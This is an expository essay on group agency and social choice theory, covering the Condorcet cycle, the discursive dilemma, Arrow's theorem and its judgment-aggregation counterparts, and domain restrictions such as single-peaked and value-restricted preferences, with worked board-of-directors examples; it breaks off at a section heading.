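# Group agency and Arrow-style impossibility results: how restrictions on members let a group have beliefs and goals

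## What it means to say that a group believes or wants something

A group agent is an organised collective that forms beliefs and goals and acts on them coherently enough for others to treat it as a single agent. The usual examples are companies, courts, churches, trade unions, political parties and states. People often speak of groups this way, saying that a central bank expects inflation to fall or that a government wants a treaty. Economists do the same when they model a firm as having preferences of its own, as do students of international relations with countries. Philosophers use "attitude" for beliefs, judgments, preferences and goals alike, and they ask how a collective could have any attitudes when all the thinking goes on in its members, who often disagree.

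When a group forms its preferences and beliefs by voting, it can end up with preferences that run in a circle or beliefs that contradict one another, even if its members are reasonable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem with preferences extends well beyond majority voting, and later authors proved a counterpart for beliefs. One response is to limit the combinations of views that the group has to handle, by restricting either what members may think or who may join.

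### Agency as a matter of function

In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List defines an agent as any system that represents its surroundings, has goals concerning them, and can act on those goals in light of its representations. The definition is functional, so a belief is whatever state of the system represents the world, and a desire is whatever state sets its goals. The system can be made of anything and need not be conscious. Humans and dogs meet the definition, and List accepts that a thermostat does too, in a trivial way.

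Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, puts more weight on flexibility. A sunflower turns reliably towards the sun, but it adjusts to hardly any variation except the angle of the light, so Pettit does not count it as an agent. His simplest example of an agent is a robot that sets fallen bottles and cups upright on a table. The robot has to register each object's size and position and use that information to control its wheels and grip. A system that keeps pursuing its goal as circumstances change therefore needs representations as well as goals.

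The same test separates group agents from people who merely act together. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They share an aim and carry out a plan. But nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the sand, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. An observer could only guess what such helpful people would have thought of. A corporation, by contrast, has procedures for revising its aims and assumptions when conditions change, and the procedures outlast any particular employee. Its beliefs are the states of the organisation that guide its conduct. An airline's belief that fuel will become more expensive might consist of an approved forecast, a budget line and a standing instruction that together lead its treasury desk to buy fuel in advance.

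Philosophers dispute whether such an organisation is really an agent or only resembles one. The question arises only for organisations that can do what the functional account requires.

### Why inconsistency gets in the way

When we explain an agent's actions by its beliefs and goals, we show that the actions make sense given those beliefs and goals. If a firm wants a larger market share and believes that low prices will win it, its competitors can expect a price cut. Now suppose that the firm prefers building a new plant to buying a rival, buying the rival to paying out its cash, and paying out its cash to building the plant. Whichever option it takes, it prefers another, so a lender or supplier cannot use its preferences to predict what it will do. Contradictory beliefs cause a similar problem, because a firm that believes both that demand will rise and that demand will not rise has as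 much reason to hire workers as to dismiss them.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that if a group with a purpose acts on conflicting judgments, its actions cannot all advance that purpose, and it cannot credibly claim that they do. It will lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders. His later paper adds a point about accountability. A person who fails to act on a professed belief can sometimes plead that she misread her own mind. Pettit argues that a group has no such excuse, because the statements of its authorised voice determine its attitudes. But if that voice has affirmed both sides of a contradiction, creditors and customers have little to hold the group to, since either course of action would fit something it had affirmed.

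List holds groups to the same standard of consistency as people. A group can have local lapses in rationality and still be an agent, and only pervasive irrationality defeats the claim that it is one. Individual people commit elementary fallacies of probability, change their choices when someone rewords the options, and sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, yet nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. List's explanation is that these lapses are local and that we already have good reason to regard any given human being as an agent. For a group, whoever claims that it is an agent has to show it. We explain a stampede, for example, by the way frightened individuals collide, without attributing confused beliefs to the crowd.

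Under this concession, a group that rarely contradicts itself could still count as an agent. Pettit argues that the voting problems matter even so, because majority voting can prevent a group from resolving its contradictions. A person who notices that two of her beliefs conflict can give one up, but a group bound to follow the majority on every question can do so only if a member changes a vote or the group breaks its own rule.

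### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

Not every statement about what "they" think concerns a group agent. List distinguishes three kinds of collective attitude.

An *aggregate* attitude summarises what individuals think. For example, climate scientists as a community believe that humans are changing the climate, in the sense that most of them believe it. The summary depends on the rule used to produce it, such as taking the majority view, the average or the median. An observer can summarise the attitudes of people who have never heard of one another, such as everyone born in a given year.

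A *common* attitude is one that every member holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe is held by everyone, and so on. For example, a banknote keeps its value because people believe it is valuable and expect one another to keep believing it.

A *corporate* attitude belongs to the group as an agent and guides what the group does. In List's view, the United States Supreme Court can have such attitudes. Most members need not share a corporate attitude or even know of it. For example, a state may act on a belief, held through its intelligence services, that most citizens have never considered.

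The theorems matter chiefly for corporate attitudes, because a group agent needs attitudes that fit together on the questions it must act on, even when its members disagree. The theorems also apply to any other rule that turns individual views into collective ones, including opinion polls. But a poll whose majorities contradict one another is just an accurate report of a divided population, and nobody has to act on all the answers at once. Common attitudes, the views all members share, are consistent if each member's views are, but a group that relied on those alone would have no view wherever its members disagreed.

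### Profiles, rules and domains

A *profile* is a list of attitudes with one entry for each member. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) define it this way for judgments and require each entry to be complete (for every proposition under discussion, the member accepts either it or its negation), free of contradiction, and closed under logic (the member accepts whatever follows from what she already accepts). For preferences, each entry is a ranking of the options.

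An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes each admissible profile to a set of group attitudes. The most familiar is majority voting on every question. The rule's *domain* is the set of profiles it must handle. With a *universal domain*, the rule must accept every profile in which each member is individually rational. A *domain restriction* removes some of these profiles. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) restricts the domain to profiles in which members' judgments share a certain structure, and proves that the impossibility result no longer holds there.

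A restriction of this kind limits which combinations of views can occur among the group's members, and it need not rule out any individual view.

### A circle of goals

Ana, Ben and Carla are the three directors of a company that can build a plant, buy a rival or pay out its spare cash. They rank the options as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Build | Buy | Pay out |
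| Ben | Buy | Pay out | Build |
| Carla | Pay out | Build | Buy |

The board votes on the options two at a time. Ana and Carla prefer building to buying, so building wins by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer buying to paying out, and Ben and Carla prefer paying out to building. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each director ranks the options consistently. This is the Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who discovered it.

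The board could still reach a decision by voting on one pair and then putting the winner against the remaining option. If it begins with building against buying, building wins and then loses to paying out. If it begins with buying against paying out, buying wins and then loses to building. In each case the option introduced last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the outcome, which is a reason to doubt that the outcome is the company's goal.

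Three options allow six strict rankings, so three directors can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Twelve of them produce a cycle. If those twelve never occurred, pairwise majority voting would always give this board a consistent ranking. Yet a sensible director could hold any of the rankings in those twelve profiles. Carla's ranking produces a cycle only when combined with Ana's and Ben's, and never when the other two directors agree with each other.

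### A contradiction among beliefs

The same board now considers whether the company will run short of capacity. Let *p* be the proposition that demand will rise next year, and *q* the proposition that the company will run short. The directors also have to judge "if *p* then *q*", which logicians count as false only when *p* is true and *q* is false.

| | *p* | if *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
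| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ana expects demand to rise and cause a shortage. Ben also expects demand to rise but thinks the company can meet it. Carla agrees with Ana that higher demand would cause a shortage, but she expects neither. Each director's views are consistent, but the majority accepts that demand will rise, accepts that a rise would cause a shortage, and denies that there will be a shortage. These three judgments cannot all be true.

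Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It arises because Ana and Ben form the majority for the first premise, Ana and Carla form the majority for the second, and only Ana accepts both. Each director has four consistent sets of answers to choose from, which makes 64 possible profiles for the board. Here too, only a minority cause trouble, with six giving a contradictory majority. These counts don't measure how often a real board would reach a contradiction, since real directors do not form their opinions at random.

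### From the courts to groups in general

The problem of inconsistent majority judgments came out of American law. Theories of adjudication had mostly pictured a judge deciding alone, although appeal judges nearly always sit in panels. To correct this, Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, first distinguished two things that groups do when they vote. One is preference aggregation, as when a parent lets three children choose between the cinema and miniature golf, and their preferences count because the children hold them. The other is judgment aggregation, as when three stewards rule on whether one jockey cut off another, and their votes are evidence about something that is true or false whatever the stewards think. Kornhauser and Sager placed courts in the second category. They were fairly hopeful about the results, arguing that a court will be consistent from case to case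 if each of its judges is, but that the coherence of the law it produces also depends on how far the judges share an understanding of what coherence requires.

*The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager 1993) discusses a sharper difficulty, the doctrinal paradox. Suppose three judges must decide a contract claim, and the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach. Another finds conduct that would have breached the contract, but thinks the contract invalid. The third finds both. The defendant wins two to one if the court counts votes on liability, but loses if it counts votes on each issue and draws the conclusion from the results. Kornhauser and Sager recommended that judges face the conflict openly and take a "metavote" on which method to use.

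Pettit argued that the same problem can arise outside courts. In one of his examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a device that protects against electrocution. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these conditions, so every condition passes by two to one, but all three workers reject the sacrifice. If the group reasons from the conditions that majorities accept, it will conclude that the sacrifice is worthwhile, which none of its members believes.

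A group may make these judgments at different times. Pettit describes a party that votes in March against raising taxes, in June for more defence spending, and in September on whether to spend more elsewhere. A majority may favour that too, even though each member's own views on tax and spending are consistent. The party could then drop an earlier commitment instead of overruling the latest vote, an option that the courtroom version left out. Pettit concluded that a group must choose between following its members' views on each question, which risks contradiction, and keeping its judgments consistent, which sometimes means overruling a majority. List and Pettit then proved that the difficulty affects many rules besides majority voting. In a companion paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), they compared it with the Condorcet cycle, as a symptom of a more general impossibility.

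Pettit also holds that any group pursuing a purpose over time will face the dilemma, because its past judgments accumulate and constrain its new ones. Past judgments do accumulate, but they cause a conflict only when the majority on a new question rejects what they imply, which depends on the mix of views among the members. Directors who all thought like Ana would never face such a conflict, and neither would many boards whose members disagree. Can a group have consistent beliefs and goals that still reflect its members' views, and must it limit its membership to get them?

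## Arrow's theorem and its counterpart for beliefs

A board whose majority preferences form a cycle could try another voting method. Condorcet and many after him studied how particular methods behave. Arrow instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts, listed properties that an acceptable rule should have and asked which rules have them all. He proved that no rule has them all when there are three or more options.

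### Arrow's conditions

Arrow takes a finite group of people and a fixed list of options. Each member ranks the options and may rank some of them equal. A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of options. It is transitive if, when *x* ranks no lower than *y*, and *y* no lower than *z*, *x* also ranks no lower than *z*. In its modern form, the theorem concerns five conditions on an aggregation rule:

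- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every profile of complete and transitive rankings.
- *Group ordering*: for every profile it accepts, the rule gives the group a complete and transitive ranking.
- *Pareto principle*: if every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence*: how the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- *No dictator*: there is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the other members prefer.

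If there are more than two options, no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions. With only two, majority voting satisfies them, because majority preferences can form a circle only among three or more options.

Universal domain requires a rule to handle many profiles, even for a small board. There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties are allowed, so three directors can form 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles, compared with 216 without ties.

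Independence is the least obvious of the conditions. Suppose Ben moves paying out cash from second place to last. He still prefers buying to building, and nobody else's ranking has changed, so independence requires the company to rank building against buying as it did before. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence because the vote between building and buying doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about paying out.

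The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that when tastes change we have "a new world and a new order", and that the new order need not resemble the old one. His objection is compatible with universal domain, since a rule could accept every profile and still treat each one separately. But anyone who agrees with Little has a reason to reject independence, which the proof uses throughout.

### How power spreads from one pair of options to all

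A coalition is any set of members, from one person to the whole group. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) calls a coalition *decisive* for *x* over *y* if the group prefers *x* to *y* whenever everyone in the coalition does, whatever the other members prefer. The Pareto principle makes the whole group decisive for every pair of options. A dictator is a single person who is decisive for every pair. To prove that there must be a dictator, we need to show that a coalition decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair, and that a decisive coalition of two or more people always contains a smaller decisive coalition.

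Suppose Ana can get the company to prefer building to buying even when Ben and Carla both prefer buying. Now suppose Ana ranks building first, buying second and paying out last. Ben and Carla put buying first, and they may rank building and paying out however they like. By our first supposition, the company prefers building to buying. All three directors prefer buying to paying out, so by the Pareto principle the company does too. Since its ranking is transitive, it must prefer building to paying out.

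But Ana is the only director whose ranking of building and paying out we have fixed. By independence, the company therefore prefers building to paying out in every profile in which Ana does. This makes her decisive for building over paying out, though we assumed only that she could prevail on building against buying.

A similar profile works when we replace the winning option instead of the losing one. Suppose Ana ranks paying out first, building second and buying last, while Ben and Carla both put building last and rank the other two as they like. Everyone prefers paying out to building, and the company prefers building to buying because Ana does. The company therefore prefers paying out to buying. Again, only Ana's view on that pair was fixed.

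Ana therefore remains decisive if we swap either option in a pair for a third. Three swaps reverse the original pair. Because she is decisive for building over buying, she is also decisive for building over paying out, therefore for buying over paying out, and therefore for buying over building. We can swap in any further options the same way, so she is decisive for every pair. The same argument works with a coalition in place of Ana.

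Each of these steps works only if its profile is in the domain. If the directors all regarded buying as a compromise between building and paying out, and nobody ever ranked it last, Ana could not hold the ranking that we used to replace the winning option. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last.

### How a decisive coalition shrinks to one person

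We start with the whole board and separate Carla from the other two. Suppose Ana and Ben both rank building first, buying second and paying out last, while Carla ranks paying out first, building second and buying last. All three prefer building to buying, so the company does too. If the company also prefers building to paying out, Ana and Ben have prevailed against Carla, and since prevailing on one pair makes a group decisive for every pair, they are decisive for all of them. Otherwise the company ranks paying out at least as high as building, and therefore above buying. Only Carla prefers paying out to buying, so she has prevailed alone and is a dictator.

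Now suppose that Ana and Ben are the decisive pair, and that the members' preferences form the Condorcet cycle: Ana ranks the options build, buy, pay out; Ben ranks them buy, pay out, build; and Carla ranks them pay out, build, buy. Ana and Ben both prefer buying to paying out, so the company must too. If the company ranks buying above building, Ben has prevailed alone, because Ana and Carla both prefer building. If it ranks building at least as high as buying, it must also rank building above paying out, and Ana has prevailed alone, because Ben and Carla both prefer paying out. In either case, the company has a dictator.

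For a bigger group, the proof in *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) repeats the split until one member is left. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* has a more abstract version, in which the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter, so any two of them overlap and the overlap is also decisive. In a finite group, we can keep taking overlaps until we reach a single person.

For three directors who never rank options equal, the impossibility arises from the twelve profiles that produce a Condorcet cycle. The proof uses a cyclical profile only in its last step, and any of the twelve would do, so the proof still works if even one of them stays in the domain. If we remove all twelve, pairwise majority voting satisfies the other four conditions on the 204 profiles that remain.

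### A theorem about judgments

List and Pettit proved the first result of this kind for judgments. Their theorem assumes that the agenda, which is the set of propositions and negations the group must judge, contains two logically unrelated propositions, *p* and *q*, and their conjunction. List (2008) points out in *Judgment aggregation* that "*p* or *q*" or "if *p* then *q*" can replace the conjunction, so the theorem covers the board's agenda about demand and capacity.

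They require the group's judgments to be as complete and consistent as each member's, and to include whatever follows from them. They also impose three conditions on the rule, starting with universal domain. *Anonymity* means that the result stays the same if members trade judgments, so everyone counts equally. *Systematicity* means that if exactly the same members accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither, and that the same pattern of acceptance gives the same result in every profile. No rule for a group of two or more satisfies all these requirements.

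The board's votes on demand and capacity are enough to prove this for three members. Two directors accept *p* (demand will rise), two accept "if *p* then *q*", and two accept not-*q* (the company will not run short). Anonymity means the company's judgment can't depend on which two directors support a proposition, and systematicity means it can't depend on which proposition they support. The company must therefore accept all three propositions, which contradict each other, or reject all three. Rejecting them is also inconsistent, because the company would then hold that both *p* and "if *p* then *q*" are false, and the conditional can be false only when *p* is true.

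For an agenda with two propositions and their conjunction, List and Pettit extend the argument to any odd number of members by adding people in pairs whose votes cancel out. For an even number, the argument relies on a tie, where a proposition and its negation have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

This argument applies not only to majority voting but also to rules that require two-thirds support or unanimity, and even to a rule that always follows the minority. But List and Pettit assume more than Arrow does. Their anonymity condition forbids any unequal weighting of members, whereas Arrow forbids only a dictator. Their systematicity condition is also stronger than independence, because it requires the same test for every proposition. It would rule out a cautious board's policy of requiring more support to accept that the company will run short than to deny it, and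 List and Pettit regard it as the more controversial of the two conditions. A closer counterpart to Arrow's theorem would replace systematicity with independence.

### Which sets of propositions cause the trouble

*Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2005, published in a journal in 2007) proves a counterpart of Arrow's theorem for beliefs. Dokow and Holzman independently proved one too. Both pairs built on earlier work by the economists Nehring and Puppe. Whether the weaker conditions are enough for an impossibility depends on how the propositions on the agenda are connected.

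A set of propositions is *minimally inconsistent* if they cannot all be true together, but could be if any one of them were removed. The set containing *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and the denial of *q* is an example. If an agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, majority voting produces a contradiction for some profile. Otherwise it never does. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, calls agendas with such a set *non-simple*.

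Another property is easier to motivate with an example. Suppose the board judges whether demand will rise, whether a rival will expand, and whether one will happen if and only if the other does. A consistent director accepts either exactly one of these propositions or all three. Suppose also that the company accepts exactly the propositions that an odd number of its three directors accept. Each director accepts an odd number of propositions, and three odd numbers add up to an odd number, so the company also accepts one proposition or all three, and its judgments are always consistent. Dietrich and List give a rule of this kind, crediting Dokow and Holzman.

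This is a bad rule, because the company believes that demand will rise if only Ana believes it, but stops believing it if Ben comes to agree with her. The rule still satisfies anonymity and systematicity, so a theorem has to exclude it in some other way. One way is to add *monotonicity*, the requirement that extra support never turns acceptance into rejection. The other is to consider only agendas on which the rule can produce inconsistent beliefs. List calls these agendas *even-number-negatable*, because they have a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate an even number of its members. In the board's original example, we can negate both *p* and the denial of *q*. The resulting propositions are that demand will not rise, that a rise would cause a shortage, and that there will be a shortage, which could all be true.

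The last property is *path-connectedness*. An agenda is path-connected if we can get from any proposition on it to any other through a chain of conditional entailments. A proposition *p* conditionally entails *q* if *p*, together with other propositions on the agenda, implies *q*. Those other propositions must be consistent with *p* and, separately, with the denial of *q*. For example, *p* conditionally entails *q* with the help of "if *p* then *q*".

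The theorem for path-connected, even-number-negatable agendas is very close to Arrow's. On these agendas, a rule is a dictatorship if it satisfies universal domain, always gives complete and consistent judgments, bases the group's judgment on each proposition only on members' judgments on that proposition, and accepts whatever all members accept. For groups of three or more, Dokow and Holzman also proved the converse, that if an agenda lacks at least one of the two properties, some non-dictatorial rule satisfies the same conditions. List sets out four results of this form, all of which assume universal domain and complete, consistent group judgments.

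| The agenda is | The rule satisfies | The only possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| Non-simple and even-number-negatable | Systematicity | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships |
| Non-simple | Systematicity and monotonicity | Dictatorships |
| Path-connected and even-number-negatable | Independence and unanimity | Dictatorships |
| Path-connected | Independence, unanimity and monotonicity | Dictatorships |

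Under an inverse dictatorship, the group always accepts the opposite of what one particular member accepts.

The board's agenda about demand and capacity is not path-connected, as Dietrich and List observe of an agenda with the same form. A chain leads from *p* to *q*, but none leads back. So the board should be able to avoid the impossibility while keeping independence, and the following rule does so. The company accepts that demand will rise only if all three directors accept it, and otherwise holds that demand will not rise. It rejects "if *p* then *q*" only if all three reject it, and it treats *q* the same way.

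This rule never produces a contradiction. If the company accepts *p* and rejects *q*, then every director does too. Every director therefore rejects "if *p* then *q*", and so does the company. Conversely, if the company rejects "if *p* then *q*", then every director rejects it, which means every director accepts *p* and rejects *q*, and so does the company.

Under this rule, the votes of Ana, Ben and Carla lead the company to believe that demand will not rise, that a rise would cause a shortage, and that there will be a shortage anyway. These beliefs are consistent, but no director holds all three. Only Ana expects a shortage, and she expects it because she thinks demand will rise, which the company denies. A group can satisfy every condition of the stronger theorem except an agenda condition and still have beliefs that reflect its members' reasoning badly.

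### Why the proof works for judgments

The proof for judgments resembles the proof of Arrow's theorem. List calls a coalition *winning* for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition when all the coalition's members and no one else accept it. If one proposition conditionally entails another, every coalition that is winning for the first is also winning for the second. Because the agenda is path-connected, the same coalitions are then winning for every proposition. Even-number-negatability ensures that a winning coalition is still winning after more people join it.

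We can shrink a coalition by using a minimally inconsistent set of propositions. For simplicity, suppose the set contains only three, *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose also that Ana and Ben form a winning coalition, that Ana and Carla form another, and that the directors vote as follows.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes |

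Each director accepts two of the three propositions, and those two are consistent. The company accepts *a*, because Ana and Ben do, and *b*, because Ana and Carla do. It therefore has to reject *c*. But only Ana rejects *c*, so her judgment on *c* prevails over the other two directors'. As before, the proof requires the domain to include a profile in which each director rejects a different member of an inconsistent set.

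### Turning preferences into judgments

Arrow's theorem for strict rankings (rankings without ties) is a special case of this result. A ranking can be translated into a set of judgments about which option in each pair is better. Someone who ranks building above buying accepts the proposition "building is better than buying". The rules for a coherent ranking become part of the logic. For instance, it counts as a contradiction to hold that building is better than buying, buying is better than paying out, and paying out is better than building.

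Here are the directors' cyclical rankings in this form.

| | Building is better than buying | Buying is better than paying out | Building is better than paying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The answers follow the same pattern as in the board's contradiction about demand and capacity, except that Ben and Carla have swapped places. The Condorcet cycle is thus a discursive dilemma about which options are better than others.

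To apply the theorem, Dietrich and List check that this agenda has the required properties. The three propositions that make up a circle are minimally inconsistent. Reversing two of them gives a consistent ranking, with paying out first, buying second and building last, so the agenda is even-number-negatable. It is also path-connected, because "building is better than buying" implies "building is better than paying out" given "buying is better than paying out", and similar steps lead from any comparison to any other. The proof of Arrow's theorem uses the same steps to extend Ana's power.

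The conditions carry over too. Independence about propositions becomes independence about pairs of options, and unanimity, the requirement that the group accept whatever all its members accept, becomes the Pareto principle. Only a dictatorship satisfies all the conditions, which is Arrow's conclusion. List and Pettit had earlier derived a theorem about rankings from their own result on judgments. Their theorem didn't need the Pareto principle, but it kept the stronger requirements of equal weight for members and equal treatment of options. Dietrich and List dropped those requirements but had to assume unanimity.

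When members may rank options equal, the translated conditions are slightly stronger than Arrow's, so the result is a slightly weaker form of his theorem. One might also object to the translation on the grounds that a preference is a kind of desire, and a member can believe building is better without wanting to build. Dietrich and List reply that we can read a member's entry as a list of propositions she wants to be true, such as that the group prefers building to buying. The mathematics is the same on either reading.

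Treating judgments as preferences is harder than the reverse. Separate propositions do not exclude one another as options do, so we would have to make each complete set of answers an option. List and Pettit point out that a member's judgments then show only her favourite option, her own set of answers, and not how she ranks the rest. The same votes are compatible with many rankings of the remaining sets, and some of those rankings produce no cycle even though the votes produce a discursive dilemma. Judgment aggregation therefore looks like the more general theory, although Dietrich and List leave open whether someone could find a useful translation from judgments to preferences.

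### What the theorems leave open

Arrow proved that every rule fails at least one of his conditions somewhere in the universal domain. This result is compatible with every group having a coherent ranking available to it. Even when Ana, Ben and Carla form a circle, the company could adopt Ana's ranking for the occasion and act on it consistently, but it could not claim that the ranking came from a rule that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, which is more than the theorem establishes.

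Despite the theorems, a group that votes by majority can be coherent. In most of the board's profiles, majority voting produces neither a cycle nor a contradiction, so a group with one of those profiles has no inconsistency to fix. Dietrich and List think their theorems are useful mainly because they show which conditions a group must relax if it wants consistent judgments.

There is still a reason to worry about profiles that have not occurred. A group agent has to remain coherent as its members change their minds, and if its consistency depends on how they happen to vote this year, it may not be consistent next year. List and Pettit defend universal domain in a similar way, arguing that a procedure could hardly be completely satisfactory if its success depended on which profile turned up. Arrow's own defence was that we often have to choose a rule before we know what people prefer, so the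 less we know, the larger the domain has to be. People writing a country's constitution may know almost nothing about the preferences of future citizens. A company that chooses its own directors knows much more about their preferences, so universal domain is a stronger condition than it needs.

Restricting the domain can change what some of the other conditions mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee member called Zelig, who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always form a majority, so the group shares every strict preference Zelig has. This makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense, although he only copies his neighbour. A rule that fails Arrow's "no dictator" condition on a restricted domain may therefore still be democratic.

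Not every restriction on members' preferences avoids the impossibility. Arrow's theorem holds without universal domain, and a typical proof needs only that members could rank some three options in every possible way. Majority voting can fail even on a domain that lacks this variety. Suppose that three people are dividing a pie, and each cares only about the size of their own slice. This rules out many profiles, including every one in which somebody prefers a smaller slice. But majority voting still fails with these three divisions of the pie, in percentages:

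| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Division 2 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Division 3 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Ben and Carla prefer division 2 to division 1, Ana and Carla prefer division 3 to division 2, and Ana and Ben prefer division 1 to division 3. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though we know exactly what each person wants.

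## Restrictions on preferences that give a group consistent goals

Ana, Ben and Carla must decide how much the company will invest next year. They can choose a low, middle or high figure, and they rank the three as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Low | Middle | High |
| Ben | Middle | High | Low |
| Carla | High | Middle | Low |

Ben and Carla prefer middle to low, Ana and Ben prefer middle to high, and Ben and Carla prefer high to low. The company therefore ranks middle first, high second and low last.

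Suppose Carla decides that the middle investment would be the worst, because it would cost a lot without being enough to win the market. Her new ranking is high, low, middle. Ana and Carla now prefer low to middle, Ana and Ben still prefer middle to high, and Ben and Carla still prefer high to low, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Carla has only swapped her last two options, but the company no longer has a ranking.

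### Single-peaked preferences

The first set of rankings is *single-peaked*, a property the economist Duncan Black identified in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options in a line so that every member has a favourite and likes the options less the further they lie from it on either side. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the examples of a parliament choosing a tax rate and housemates setting a thermostat. A politician whose ideal income tax rate is 20% is unlikely to put 70% second and 40% third.

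The members have to share the line, but they can disagree about where on it the best option lies. They can also rank two options on opposite sides of their favourite in either order. Ben, whose favourite is the middle figure, could put either high or low second.

We can test for single-peakedness by checking that, for any three options, nobody ranks the one between the other two as the worst of the three. Carla's new ranking fails this test because it puts middle last. Rearranging the line would not help, because each option is now somebody's worst (low is Ben's, middle is Carla's and high is Ana's), and one of them has to go between the other two.

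Fixing the line in advance rules out some individual rankings, since only four of the six ways to rank three options are single-peaked from low to high. If the line can be any ordering of the options, every ranking is acceptable on its own, and the restriction applies only to combinations of rankings. Of the board's 216 possible profiles, 168 are single-peaked on some line. The 48 excluded profiles include every profile that produces a cycle and 36 that do not.

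### Why the median member's favourite wins

Suppose the group has an odd number of members, and we line them up by their favourite options. Then the median member's favourite beats every other option in a pairwise vote. If the other option lies to the left, the median member and everyone to her right prefer her favourite to it, and together they are a majority. The same holds in reverse for an option to the right. In the original example, Ben is the median member, so the company's first choice is the middle figure.

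The rest of the majority's ranking is consistent too, because any two majorities have at least one member in common. Suppose one majority prefers low to middle, a second prefers middle to high, and a third prefers high to low. Some member belongs to both the first and third majorities, so she ranks high above low and low above middle. That makes middle her worst option, which single-peakedness forbids. A cycle in the other direction is impossible for the same reason. Majority voting on single-peaked profiles therefore satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain.

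With an even number of members, ties can cause a milder problem. Suppose two directors rank the options middle, low, high and two rank them high, middle, low. High ties with both middle and low, although all four directors prefer middle to low. If we treat a tie as indifference, the company's preferences are not transitive, but its strict preferences still never form a cycle. Giving one director a casting vote solves the problem, since it has the same effect as adding another director with her preferences.

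The median member decides the group's first choice, but she can lose other votes. Suppose the board adds the option of investing nothing.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | None | Low | Middle | High |
| Ben | Low | Middle | High | None |
| Carla | Middle | Low | None | High |
| Majority | Low | Middle | None | High |

These preferences are single-peaked, and Ben is again the median member. The company has the same first choice as Ben, but Ana and Carla outvote him on whether investing nothing is better than a high investment. The company therefore has a consistent ranking that none of its directors holds. Elkind and colleagues prove that with an odd number of members, the majority's ranking is always single-peaked on the same line as the members' rankings.

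### When the middle option is the worst

Carla's view that half-measures are worst was reasonable, and the board would have ranked its options consistently if everyone had shared it. The economist Ken-ichi Inada showed that majority voting also gives a consistent ranking when preferences are *single-caved*, which means that every member has a least favourite point on the line and likes options more the further they lie from it. Turning everyone's ranking upside down gives single-peaked preferences, so the majority's ranking must be consistent. People deciding where to put a polluting factory often have such preferences, because each wants it as far from home as possible. Every member's favourite lies at one end of the line, so the group also chooses one of the ends.

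The board's cycle came from mixing two kinds of preference. Ana and Ben had single-peaked preferences from low to high, while Carla's were single-caved. A town could face the same problem when choosing where along a road to build a school, if some residents want it nearby and others want it far away. Majority preferences could form a cycle even if everyone agreed on the order of the sites along the road.

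### Value restriction

Amartya Sen proposed a weaker condition in 1966. Preferences are *value-restricted* if, for any three options, there is one that nobody ranks best of the three, or one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks worst. Single-peaked preferences satisfy this because there is always an option that nobody ranks worst, and single-caved preferences do because there is always one that nobody ranks best.

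If all preferences are strict, value restriction holds exactly when no three members' rankings of any three options form a Condorcet cycle. Majority voting then avoids cycles, because any two majorities overlap, and so a majority cycle would require members who hold each of the three rankings in a Condorcet cycle.

Value restriction is also necessary in one sense. Suppose each member may hold any ranking from a fixed list, whatever the others hold, and the group has an odd number of members, at least three. If the list contains three rankings that form a Condorcet cycle, the members could divide among those rankings in a way that produces a majority cycle. So majority voting is guaranteed to give a ranking only if the list is value-restricted. A particular group can still have a majority ranking without meeting this condition. For example, if four more directors joined the board after Carla's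 change of mind and all shared Ben's ranking, they would outvote the others on every pair.

In *Majority voting on restricted domains*, Dietrich and List (2007) call Sen's condition the most general of the classic ones, but say it has a technical flavour and no straightforward interpretation. Members' preferences could satisfy it for a different reason in each set of three options. Directors might all think of investment as running from low to high, but it is harder to see why their preferences would happen to avoid every Condorcet cycle.

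### Lining up the members

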